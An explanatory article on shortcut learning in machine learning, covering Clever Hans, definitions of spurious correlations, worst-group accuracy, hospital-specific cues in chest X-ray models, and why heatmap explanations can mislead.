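# Interpretability and reliability as reasons to remove shortcuts from datasets

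## What is a dataset shortcut, and why do models learn it?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule based on a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data but is not part of the task the model is meant to learn. A program meant to recognise cows may detect grass instead, and one meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays may detect which hospital took the image. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s.

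The horse Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission, and a commission that examined Hans in 1904 found no trickery. In his 1907 book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes tests that changed one condition at a time. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card. When he wore large blinders, he answered 89% of questions correctly if he could still see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it as the taps reached the right number.

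Hans really did answer correctly at exhibitions, but more exhibitions could not have shown how, because the questioner knew the answer and could give it away. Showing what the horse had learned required trials in which the questioner's cues no longer matched the correct answer. Similarly, if a model's test data contains the same shortcut as its training data, a high score doesn't show whether the model learned the task or the shortcut.

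### Terms and definitions

Most work on shortcuts concerns models that map an input, such as an image, to a label, the answer that the dataset records for it. A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, from a single pixel to the shape of a wing. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to make its average error on the training examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

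Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is the label, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label. Developers then run a held-out test on unseen examples from the same source as the training data. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on more data from that source. It is much weaker evidence that the model will do well under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from the training data.

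The formula does not specify how the model should reach its answers. That information has to come from outside the data, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) bases its definition of a shortcut on it. A task maps a set of input features, $F_{\text{input}}$, to a set of target features, $F_{\text{target}}$. The input features relevant to solving the task in the intended way form a subset, $F_{\text{relevant}} \subseteq F_{\text{input}}$. These are the core features, such as the signs of disease in an X-ray or the build of a bird. A correlation between any other input feature and the target is spurious, and it becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. A dataset can therefore contain a spurious correlation without a model learning a shortcut, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

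Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on its relevance to the task, however strongly it correlates with the label. A feature that matched the label every time would still be spurious if it were irrelevant to the task. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is spurious because the aim is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the aim were to classify it by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious.

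Spurious correlations have two origins. Some exist in the world, and Steinmann and colleagues call these world-induced. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a representative sample of photographs would link the birds to watery backgrounds. Other correlations are sampling-induced, meaning they come from how the dataset was put together. If the only photographer who signs pictures happens to photograph waterbirds, the dataset will link signatures to waterbirds, though no such link exists in nature. Most sampling-induced correlations are accidental, but some are deliberate, as when an attacker plants a coloured patch in training images so that the patch will later trigger a chosen answer.

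Statisticians use "spurious" in a different sense, to describe a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither affects the other, since both depend on the phase of the moon, but the correlation is stable and could be useful for prediction. A non-causal correlation is therefore not always dangerous.

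*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), an older and very influential paper, defines shortcuts as decision rules that fit the training data and pass a held-out test but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set. Only the intended solution works on all three. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

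The definition by relevance and the definition by failure usually cover the same rules, but they differ when a spurious correlation always holds. Suppose that every waterbird ever photographed stood in front of water. A model that detected only water would then pass every test on real photographs. It would have learned a shortcut under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, which is based on relevance, but not under Geirhos and colleagues', which is based on failure. Relevance is the better starting point for asking why we should remove shortcuts, because if we define them by failure, all of them are unreliable by definition.

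Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, try to make the notion fully formal. Their core feature is strict: any two inputs must share its value exactly when they share a label. A shortcut is then a relation between two features, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, given a particular model. Take all pairs of inputs that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$, and call this set $\Omega_\alpha$; the set $\Omega_\beta$ is the reverse. For each set compute

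$$S_k(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)}-\delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)}\;\big|\;(X_i,X_j)\in\Omega_k\big]$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $\delta$ equals 1 if its two arguments match and 0 otherwise. A low value of $S_\alpha$ means that the model separates inputs which belong together because they differ in $\alpha$. If $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, then $\alpha$ is a shortcut feature relative to $\beta$, and half the difference gives the size of the bias, from 0 to 1. A model that sorted X-rays purely by a hospital tag would score −1 on pairs with different tags and the same diagnosis, and +1 on pairs with the same tag and different diagnoses, for a bias of 1. Game theory plays no part in this definition. It enters later, as a description of training.

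Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature, and that any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to the core feature. The second result shows little more than that imperfect models make mistakes. Under their definition, a model's own output is a feature, and it is a shortcut whenever the model gives both answers and gets some right and some wrong. The definition also requires a perfect core feature, which is hard to find in medicine because even an expert reading of the right evidence is sometimes wrong.

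### Why training favours shortcuts

Models learn shortcuts partly because the data do not single out the intended rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with near-equal scores on a held-out test. Training on the stars and moons is underspecified in this sense. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting state. The resulting models scored about the same on held-out data but behaved differently in tests designed to probe what they had learned. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

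Underspecification alone would leave it to chance whether a model learns a shortcut. In practice, models tend to favour simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. They built a dataset of 50,000 training images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Images in one class paired a zero with a car, and images in the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among images cut accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not affect it. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed images corrected this.

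Researchers disagree about how absolute this preference is. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a spectral analysis to the same task, treats the top-ranked components as the most important features, and finds networks that do use the photographs. A complex feature may be partly present in a network even when a simpler one determines the final answer.

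Models can favour a less predictive feature when it is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. In their synthetic data, the core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time and the competing feature 85%. They scaled up the competing feature's part of the input 64-fold, and networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. In an image version, where the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label, drawing one object larger had the same effect. That may be why models so often rely on the background,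 which fills most of a photograph, instead of the animal in front of it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images in which texture indicates the label. Networks relied on a few coarse, low-frequency cues although the many fine-grained ones predicted better.

Theory supports some of this under narrow conditions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network whose true task is to detect whether two binary inputs differ, while a simpler feature correlates directly with the label. The paper proves that under stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating a model on small random batches of examples, the simple feature suppresses the true one when the correlation is as strong as it can be. Li and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for the same method. They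 model training as a game in which the examples are players and the features they reinforce are strategies. In this game, small batches favour the core feature, and only training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut. But they make the strong assumption that separate subnetworks for the two features have already formed.

Would more data cure the problem? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a useful way to think about it. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule $p$ has a fixed part $L(p)$, the bits needed to describe the rule, and a part that grows with the number of examples $N$, the extra bits $D(p)$ per example that the rule's errors cost. A complex core rule overtakes a simple shortcut once

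$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{core}}}$$

provided that the core rule is the more predictive one. If it takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per example, the switch comes at 4,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Yet the same arithmetic can run the other way. Where the watermarks were complicated but more predictive than the digits, networks used the digits at moderate dataset sizes and abandoned them for the watermarks when given more data.

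A model may also learn a shortcut because the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) lists this as a standard explanation, along with simplicity bias. If the core feature only partly predicts the label, a classifier that maximises accuracy will use a spurious feature that adds information. The paper also shows that a classifier can rely on a spurious feature without either cause. Linear classifiers can do so even when the core feature is perfectly predictive and just as simple, because the spurious correlation leaves the groups of examples unbalanced. Noise in the core feature is still the most straightforward cause and the easiest to quantify.

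### The tagged X-rays

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a disease. Some images carry a hospital tag. The tag agrees with the label in 95% of images, where it is present for a diseased patient or absent for a healthy one. The visible signs of disease, read correctly, agree with the label in 85% of images, since some diseased patients show no signs and some healthy lungs look suspicious. These two kinds of error are independent. The expected numbers of images, which may be fractional, are as follows.

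| | Signs point to the right label | Signs point to the wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag points to the right label | 807.5 | 142.5 | 950 |
| Tag points to the wrong label | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The 50 images in which the tag points to the wrong label are the conflicting examples. A model that follows the tag makes 50 errors, and a model that follows the signs makes 150. Combining the tag and the signs does not bring the errors below 50. The two disagree in 185 images, and the tag is right in 142.5 of those, or 77%, so the best policy is to always give the tag's answer and use the signs only to adjust confidence.

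The tag on the X-rays is both simpler and more predictive than the intended feature, so the model with the best held-out score has to use it, and more X-rays from the same source would not help. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as distinct from underspecification. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case of such a tag, in which a pneumonia detector recognised hospitals partly by a metal token on the scan.

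### Two reasons to remove a shortcut

One reason to remove the tag is reliability, meaning that a model keeps performing well under the distribution shifts developers can expect it to meet. A model that reads tags may fail at a hospital that uses them differently. The other reason is interpretability, the degree to which a person can correctly understand the basis for a model's decisions. A doctor who sees a correct diagnosis will naturally assume it was based on the lungs, even if the model used the tag. Geirhos and colleagues expect progress against shortcuts to make models' behaviour more reliable and their decisions more transparent.

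To learn what a trained model bases a decision on, people often use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. It can be either one without the other. Von Osten had a plausible explanation for his horse's answers. He believed that Hans heard the questions, even those that the questioner spoke only inwardly. Horses do have keen hearing, and von Osten's own demonstrations supported this explanation. When he blocked the sound, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the horse's ears covered, and answers just as good when he asked no question at all.

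## Why do shortcuts make a model unreliable when the data change?

The accuracy of a model that relies on a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut feature matches the label, which can differ from one place to another. In the X-ray example, the hospital tag agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images, and the visible signs of disease agree in 85%. Suppose developers test one model that follows only the tag and another that follows only the signs. They test both on new images from the same source, then at a hospital that attaches tags without regard to disease, and then at one that mostly tags healthy patients.

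| Test images | Tag agrees with diagnosis | Accuracy of the tag model | Accuracy of the signs model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source (held-out test) | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Tags unrelated to disease | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Link reversed | 5% | 5% | 85% |

The tag model's accuracy always equals the share of images in which the tag agrees with the diagnosis. It is more accurate than the signs model only when that share is above 85%. A held-out test can only produce the top row, so a developer who chooses by held-out score will pick the tag model, which scores ten points higher on that test but is much worse at both of the other hospitals.

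### Worst-group accuracy

The weakness shows up in the original 1,000 images if we split them by label and tag. We assume that the tag is wrong equally often for diseased and healthy patients, and that the signs mislead equally often in every group.

| Group | Images | Accuracy of the tag model | Accuracy of the signs model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tagged | 475 | 100% | 85% |
| Healthy, untagged | 475 | 100% | 85% |
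| Diseased, untagged | 25 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, tagged | 25 | 0% | 85% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in a model's column, so it is 0% for the tag model and 85% for the signs model. The average hides the tag model's failures because the two groups it gets wrong make up only 5% of the images. If $\pi_g$ is the share of images in group $g$ and $a_g$ is the model's accuracy on that group, then its overall accuracy is

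$$A=\sum_g \pi_g\,a_g\;\ge\;\min_g a_g$$

Suppose a model uses a tag in hospital images as a shortcut, and the test images are grouped partly by whether they have the tag. The share of images in each group changes when the model is used at another hospital. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. But to compute worst-group accuracy, someone has to know about the tag and record whether each test image has it.

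Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The test set placed each kind of bird on both backgrounds equally often, so there were enough unusual cases to measure. The researchers then weighted the groups by their training shares to match the average from an ordinary held-out test. A standard image network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

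The same study found similar gaps in two other datasets. In celebrity portraits, hair colour correlated with gender, and a network that told blond hair from dark was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on its worst group. In a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nothing" were linked to contradiction. A language model trained on it to judge whether one sentence contradicted the other was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate on its worst group.

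All these networks got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group, so checking the training data group by group would not have exposed the problem. They had fitted the exceptions in the training data without learning a rule that worked on new exceptions. Average accuracy also rose very little as worst-group accuracy improved. After one pass through the training data, the bird network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Full training raised the average by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by 53 points.

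Researchers still use Waterbirds to compare methods for raising worst-group accuracy, though they have since found problems with it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, so some of the recorded errors are correct answers. The same paper reports that the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably when the mix of species within the minority group was changed. The floor in the formula does not cover this change, because the change alters accuracy within a group. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, so a good worst-group score on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will work on X-rays.

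### Pneumonia models at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for this problem in real hospital data. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept images from an Indiana hospital network for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

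A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would already give an AUC of 0.861. That ranking can't separate images from the same hospital, and the network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

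The held-out test clearly overstated how well this network detected pneumonia, but choosing a model by that test would not have meant choosing a worse one. The combined network scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained at one hospital alone scored 0.725 and 0.756, perhaps because the combined network had more images to learn from. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so all of these figures are uncertain.

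The two training sources also differed in their patients and in how they labelled images. To isolate the effect of the pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall rate at 5% and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
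|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is much better evidence than the comparison between hospitals. The more strongly the source predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on the held-out test. The balanced network had the lowest held-out score and the highest score in Indiana, though the margins of error there overlap.

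Removing the visible tag would not have been enough. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, and when NIH images were divided into 49 regions, most regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The same problem occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, so replacing a scanner could change the link between a scan's appearance and pneumonia even if the hospital stayed the same.

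### Machines of the same model

Researchers later found shortcuts in X-ray models for COVID-19 too. Pooling data only from machines of the same model may not prevent such shortcuts. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of light into tissue and builds an image from the resulting sound waves. They used calf images of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease and 142 healthy volunteers, taken on two machines of the same model. Broken sensors, electrical noise and other device flaws left traces in the images. Even after the researchers corrected for these, a network could tell the machines apart perfectly. Given only a patch 3 mm square, about 1% of the image, it still reached an AUC of 0.98.

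They then trained networks to detect the disease, varying how strongly health status was correlated with the imaging machine. In the table, a person "fits the pattern" if they are healthy and imaged on machine 1, or diseased and imaged on machine 2. The figures are AUCs from Bender and colleagues' supplement.

| People who fit the pattern in training | Test: 100% fit | Test: 75% fit | Test: 50% fit | Test: 25% fit | Test: 0% fit |
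|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 50% (no link) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The top row repeats the tag model in real images. The middle row is closer to what might happen by accident when two clinics recruit different patients. If the test data had the same 75% pattern, a developer would see 0.82 for the network that had learned to recognize the machine and 0.76 for the one that had not, and would choose the wrong network. When the pattern is fully reversed, the difference between the networks is large and statistically clear. When the test data have no pattern, the margins of error overlap.

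The images in the bottom row still contained the machine's traces, and the early layers of the network still encoded them, but they did little harm because using them did not help the network predict diagnoses in the training data. The study is limited because all the patient images came from only two of the four machines examined. One of those two was a newer version of that machine model, so some of the differences may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

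### Detectors of fake news and sarcasm

Text datasets can also contain shortcuts, such as article length. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on an Urdu collection in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The model scored 92.9% on a held-out test. On a second Urdu collection, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, its accuracy fell to 50.1%, and it classified 99.7% of the articles as fake. When a model was trained on the second collection, which lacked the large difference in length, its accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 77.3% when tested on the first.

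Haroon concludes that the first model had learned to treat long articles as fake. That fits the results well, but the evidence is indirect. When he cut every article in the first collection to at most 50 words, held-out accuracy barely changed, at 92.2%. The wording alone may have been enough to classify the articles. But the cut would also have left many real articles shorter than the fake ones, so it did not fully remove the length cue. The collections also differ in topic, since one has more politics and the other has more cricket and entertainment.

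Models trained on either of two English news collections failed on the other. A model trained on ISOT, one of the two, scored 100% on its held-out test and 50.1% on the other collection. All the real news in ISOT comes from Reuters, so a model could get a perfect score just by recognising the agency's style. Sarcasm detection held up better. A model trained on forum posts scored 78.7% on new forum posts and 64.0% on tweets, not far below the 68.5% of a model trained on tweets. The paper contradicts itself about training on tweets and testing on forum posts. In one place it reports that performance collapsed, and in another that a technical error prevented the run.

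### Which shifts do harm

A distribution shift lowers the tag model's accuracy only if it changes how often the tag agrees with the diagnosis. Suppose the tag is still right for 95% of diseased patients and 95% of healthy ones, but the new hospital has far fewer diseased patients. The tag model still scores 95%. Some shifts even favour the tag model. If a new scanner took blurrier images, so that the signs agreed with the diagnosis only 70% of the time, the signs model would drop to 70% and the tag model would stay at 95%.

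A shortcut that holds wherever the model is used therefore costs no accuracy, and removing it can lower accuracy. It can even pay on average if it fails in some places. Suppose a share $w$ of future images comes from hospitals where the tag is right 95% of the time, and the rest from hospitals where it is unrelated to disease. The tag model has the higher overall accuracy when

$$0.95w+0.50(1-w)>0.85$$

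which means when $w$ is above about 78%. That is little comfort to patients at the remaining hospitals, where the model is no better than a coin toss. Developers also rarely know $w$ in advance.

People can easily misjudge where a shortcut will work, because it may hold across hospitals but not across stages of a patient's care. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, and because doctors everywhere use them, it could pass tests at many hospitals. In an emergency department, it might then miss patients who have not yet been treated and who most need the diagnosis. Test images collected after treatment would not reveal this problem.

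*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* finds that machine learning papers typically call a correlation spurious when it does not hold at test time. By that definition, whether the tube counted as a spurious cue would depend on which patients the testers happened to include.

### Does a better held-out score mean better accuracy elsewhere?

There is substantial evidence that held-out scores are a good guide to performance on other data, although the cases so far suggest the opposite. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on everyday photographs, satellite images, wildlife pictures and other data. Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tended to have higher accuracy under distribution shift, and the relation was roughly linear. It held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths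 of training. It was weaker in some cases, including a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. If the relation held generally, developers could mostly ignore shortcuts and work on improving the held-out score.

The X-ray example shows how both findings can be right. Take a set of models that each follow the tag on a random fraction $t$ of images and the signs on the rest. Their accuracies on the held-out test and at the hospital with unrelated tags are

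$$A_{\text{held-out}}=0.85+0.10\,t,\qquad A_{\text{unrelated}}=0.85-0.35\,t$$

Each point gained on the held-out test comes with a loss of 3.5 points at the other hospital, so the line relating the two accuracies slopes downward. Among models that all ignore the tag and differ only in how well they interpret the signs, any improvement raises accuracy equally in both places, so the line slopes upward. Whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere depends on what makes the models differ and on whether the shortcut fails in the new data.

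On many of the usual benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the original data also tend to be more accurate on the shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes this pattern to test sets that leave out harmful shifts in spurious correlations. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* shows that the pattern is not strong on benchmarks in which non-causal correlations reverse. These findings matter in practice because models may be deployed on the strength of their training alone. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen, who worked on the first paper, says the field tends to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

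In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples from existing benchmarks each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of examples on which models with better held-out scores did worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

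Searching for bad examples could itself produce a downward line, so the researchers chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the upward line, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no relation, so the result does not simply reflect hard images or wrong labels. The method also does not find a large subset in just any data. On one benchmark of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear downward line held about 6% of the images. The correlation of −0.60 shows that better-scoring models tended to do worse on those X-rays, but it does not measure how much accuracy they lost.

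Noisy labels can reverse the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on changed data, so that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse when the data change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour was linked to the label. When some training labels were wrong and the networks trained until they fitted even those, networks with higher held-out accuracy had lower accuracy on data where the colour link was weaker. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, the two accuracies rose together again. This is a concern for medical datasets, where software often extracts the labels from written reports and makes mistakes.

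One method estimates accuracy on new data, without new labels, from how often pairs of models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this works well when the data have no spurious correlations, but that when they do, models agree more often than their accuracy would justify. Two models that rely on the same shortcut will agree even when both are wrong.

Worst-group accuracy on the original data does not reliably predict accuracy after the data change either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied datasets pooled from several sources, in which the link between source and label then changes. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the original distribution did not strongly correlate with worst-group accuracy after the change, while the size of the change predicted it well. Five runs is a small sample, but the X-ray arithmetic supports the same conclusion, since a developer can't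 predict the tag model's accuracy at a new hospital without knowing how that hospital uses its tags.

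## How do shortcuts make a model's decisions harder to interpret?

A model that relies on a shortcut can still answer correctly, and its users may then misunderstand what its answers are based on. In a materials science study from October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two neural networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray patterns. When X-rays pass through a metal, its regularly spaced atoms scatter them at particular angles and produce bright marks called Bragg reflections, which show what crystal structures the metal contains. Both networks had first trained on everyday photographs and finished on 250 experimental X-ray patterns. One also trained on simulated patterns in between.

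The two networks were about equally accurate in conventional tests, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026). Robustness tests and attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the answer, showed that the network trained on simulations used the Bragg reflections, while the other used background texture and pixel noise. The simulations may have helped because a simulator calculates each pattern from the crystal structure. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already used a simulator to generate patterns for this alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

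Some scores do not show whether a model uses its input. *InformedXRD* (2026) tested models that classify crystals by symmetry from X-ray patterns of powders. A common score for this task counts how often the right answer is among a model's top few guesses. A predictor with no access to the patterns matched the models on that score over the whole test set. Only a permutation test, which compares the real results with results after shuffling, showed that the models used the individual patterns.

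Interpretation can go wrong even with a post hoc explanation. The explanation may show that the model based its decision on something no expert would accept, fail to show the shortcut, or lead the reader to the wrong conclusion.

### The explanation is right and the model is at fault

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They extracted logical rules that approximate the network's decisions using named concepts. For one waterbird misclassified as a landbird, the rule included the concept "forest". The network's accuracy supports this explanation, since it correctly classified 96% of waterbirds over water and 67% of those over land.

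Here the explanation method correctly showed that the network used the background, and a better method would only have shown this more clearly. The user still lacks a good reason to accept the network's answer.

Suppose a doctor learns that a model correctly diagnosed a patient from a hospital tag on the X-ray. The doctor understands the decision, but if staff attached the tag because they already suspected the disease, the diagnosis only reflects their suspicion, and the doctor can't treat it as a second opinion.

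### Where the evidence is and what it is

Many explanations of image models are heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its contribution to the model's answer. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but one region can contain several kinds of evidence. If the heatmap highlights a bird's wing, the model may be using the wing's shape, its colour, or how sharply the camera focused on it.

A simple linear model shows why. It multiplies the value $x_j$ of each pixel by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. One simple kind of heatmap colours pixel $j$ by the product $w_jx_j$. Now suppose that each pixel value is the sum of a part $t_j$ that comes from the patient's tissue and a part $s_j$ that comes from the scanner. Then

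$$w_jx_j = w_jt_j + w_js_j$$

and the heatmap shows only the total. If a patch of lung contributes 0.8 to the score, all of that could come from signs of disease or all of it from the scanner, and the two heatmaps would look identical.

Scanners often leave traces in medical images. In the photoacoustic study by Bender and colleagues, a network could identify the imaging machine from a patch 3 mm square. A heatmap centred on diseased tissue would therefore look right to a doctor even if the network were using the machine's traces there. Blur, overall colour and fine texture cause the same problem because they can cover both the core feature and its surroundings. The heatmaps in the diffraction study were probably easier to interpret, since much of the background lies away from the Bragg reflections.

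Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained a model to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. A knee X-ray contains no visible evidence of either habit, so no location in the image would make sense as the basis for a prediction. The predictions were still often right, according to Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double-edged sword in medical research*. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reproduces heatmaps for the refried-bean predictions, with one example from each clinical site, and the highlighted areas vary from image to image. The heatmaps do not explain how these areas relate to eating beans.

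### The shortcut is missing from the inspected images

An explanation of one decision covers only the input that led to it. Suppose a model diagnoses disease whenever an X-ray carries a tag and examines the lungs when there is no tag. If 2% of images have tags and someone inspects 20 random heatmaps, the chance that none of the 20 images has a tag is

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

In that case every heatmap correctly highlights the lungs, and the inspector sees no sign of the tag rule. The inspector would need 149 random images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag. If an attacker has planted a trigger that never occurs in ordinary images, no number of ordinary images will reveal it.

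A shortcut can also work through something missing from the image. In the dataset of 1,000 X-rays described earlier, a model that relies only on the tag classifies an untagged patient as healthy because there is no tag. If the pixels where the tag would be are black, with a value of zero, then $w_jx_j$ is also zero, and the heatmap leaves that corner blank even though the missing tag determined the classification. Comparing the model's outputs for the image and a tagged copy would reveal this, but someone would first have to think of testing for tags.

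### Sensible explanations suggest the wrong rule

Even someone who has seen the relevant images may infer the wrong general rule from them. Suppose the tag in those 1,000 X-rays overlaps the lungs. A doctor looks at several heatmaps, sees the lungs highlighted, and concludes that the model diagnoses from the visible signs of disease. In 815 of the 1,000 images, the tag and the signs indicate the same answer, so the doctor will predict the model's answer correctly despite this mistaken belief, and everyday use will seem to confirm it. The doctor's predictions will be wrong only for the other 185 images, where the tag and the signs disagree.

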